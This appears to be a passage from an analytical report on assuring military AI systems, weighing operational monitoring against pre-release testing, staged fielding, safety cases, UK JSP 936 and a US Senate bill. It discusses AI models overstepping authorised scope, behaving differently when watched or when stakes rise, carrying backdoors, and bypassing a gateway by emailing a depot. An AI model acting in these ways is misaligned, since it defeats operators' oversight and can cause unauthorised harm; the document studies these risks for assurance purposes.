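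Monitoring evidence can replace test evidence only if the records are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also note that an intervention can destroy evidence. If a car brakes and no crash follows, nobody knows whether it would have crashed without braking. Likewise, when a tripwire holds one of the assistant's requests, the staff has to work out from the log whether the request would have done any harm.

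### Staged fielding

The practical answer to a risky early period is to limit what a system can do until it has a record. The planning assistant might go through four stages:

1. It runs in shadow, and nobody acts on its plans.
2. It drafts plans, and a planner files every request.
3. It files requests for a single truckload, and the gateway holds each one for two hours.
4. It files any request that its orders allow.

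Stages make an early overstep less harmful and keep harm reversible while the evidence is weak, but they don't make the model less likely to overstep. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage to a cautious estimate of how likely the system is to operate without failing for a limited period ahead. That period can lengthen as the record grows.

Littlewood and Strigini's simple formula gives a rough estimate of how many clean tasks are needed. With no prior knowledge, 900 clean tasks give a 90 per cent chance that the next 100 will also be clean. A 99 per cent chance takes 9,900 clean tasks, or 198 days, and the assistant would probably have a new model long before then. If every update restarted the record and models changed every 30 days, no model would handle more than 1,500 tasks. The staff could carry some evidence over if they had good reason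 to think the new model was at least as safe. Good first impressions wouldn't be enough, since the users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o before its release liked it.

A change of setting causes a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines when a self-driving car's record from autumn and winter can support claims about spring and summer on the same roads. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. An armed force moving from exercises to war would find it hard to claim much confidence in this. The early stages of its deployment also have low stakes, so a model that behaves differently when the stakes are high could pass all of them, and an enemy with a backdoor could wait until the last stage to use it.

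Staging works well for office tools and many logistics tools. It works less well for ship defence, because the system cannot safely practise on a small number of real missiles. The crew can begin with drones in a remote area and narrow firing limits, but the system may still not face a realistic test until the first real attack.

### A model that failed before release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the claim that only real use reveals dispositions. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model's public release, planned for October 2026, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

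This is the same kind of failure as the planning assistant's, and OpenAI found it before it could harm any customer. If the company had released the model and relied on monitoring, the first evidence might have been an unauthorised action in a customer's network. OpenAI had more access to the model than a military test office would have, and it hasn't published how often the model overstepped. But testers who look for a disposition can sometimes find it. The planning assistant's two-week trial missed its tendency to overstep partly because nobody had designed the trial to look for it.

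Failing a test is more informative than passing one, because a model that passes may have detected that it was being tested. If a model repeatedly oversteps its limits in testing, a commander has good reason not to field it, even though it may have done so because it treated the setting as a simulation. A few weeks of use without violations shouldn't outweigh those test failures.

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases that include monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. For the planning assistant, the argument might be that the trial showed few oversteps, that the gateway blocks the most harmful requests, and that a monitor catches most of the rest within an hour. Salako and Muhammad mention a related approach called Assurance 2.0, which requires engineers to list "defeaters", or reasons the argument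 might be wrong. One defeater might be that the assistant can bypass the gateway by emailing the depot.

Showing that the monitor catches most oversteps requires a detection rate, which counts of live alerts can't provide. A staff that replaced the assistant's trial with a monitor would therefore still need to test the monitor, preferably before relying on it.

### British policy and the Gillibrand bill

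Britain's Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 936*, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive covers AI from planning to use and puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires systems to perform as intended within acceptable limits, and calls for regular review and testing of those limits, particularly when a system learns over time or moves to a new setting. British policy thus treats evidence from systems in service as a reason to keep testing.

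The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand, would write a similar combination into law for "high-consequence" uses. These include support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and cyber operations with effects outside the department's systems. The bill's definition also mentions mission-critical logistics, so it could cover the planning assistant. It is separate from the bill on vendors' reports that Gillibrand introduced with Jim Banks.

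Before a high-consequence system entered service, an official at the level of an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it in writing. That official would have to ensure that the department had completed a legal review and realistic testing, including under hostile conditions where feasible. The department would also need fallback procedures, logs that investigators could use, and a way to monitor the system continuously. Approval would therefore require monitoring as well as testing. The official would apply these requirements "as appropriate to the application", which could allow lighter testing for less dangerous uses but includes no method for deciding when.

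After fielding, vendors of frontier models would have seven days to report deceptive behaviour, unauthorised autonomous action and other worrying conduct. The seven days would start when the vendor discovered behaviour that the department's guidance listed or that a reasonable person would probably consider material. This is stricter than the Banks–Gillibrand bill, which would leave that judgement to the vendor.

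The Gillibrand bill gives a weapon's operating record formal weight in one place, the renewal of an existing authorisation. Congress could authorise an autonomous weapon that the bill otherwise prohibits, but only for three years. Renewal would require the Secretary of Defense to certify that the weapon had operated within its approved parameters.

For other high-consequence uses, the bill doesn't specify whether a new model would need a new approval. If the department treated each update as part of the system it had already approved, the official's approval could be based on tests of a model no longer in use. Monitoring would then be the main evidence about the model that replaced it.
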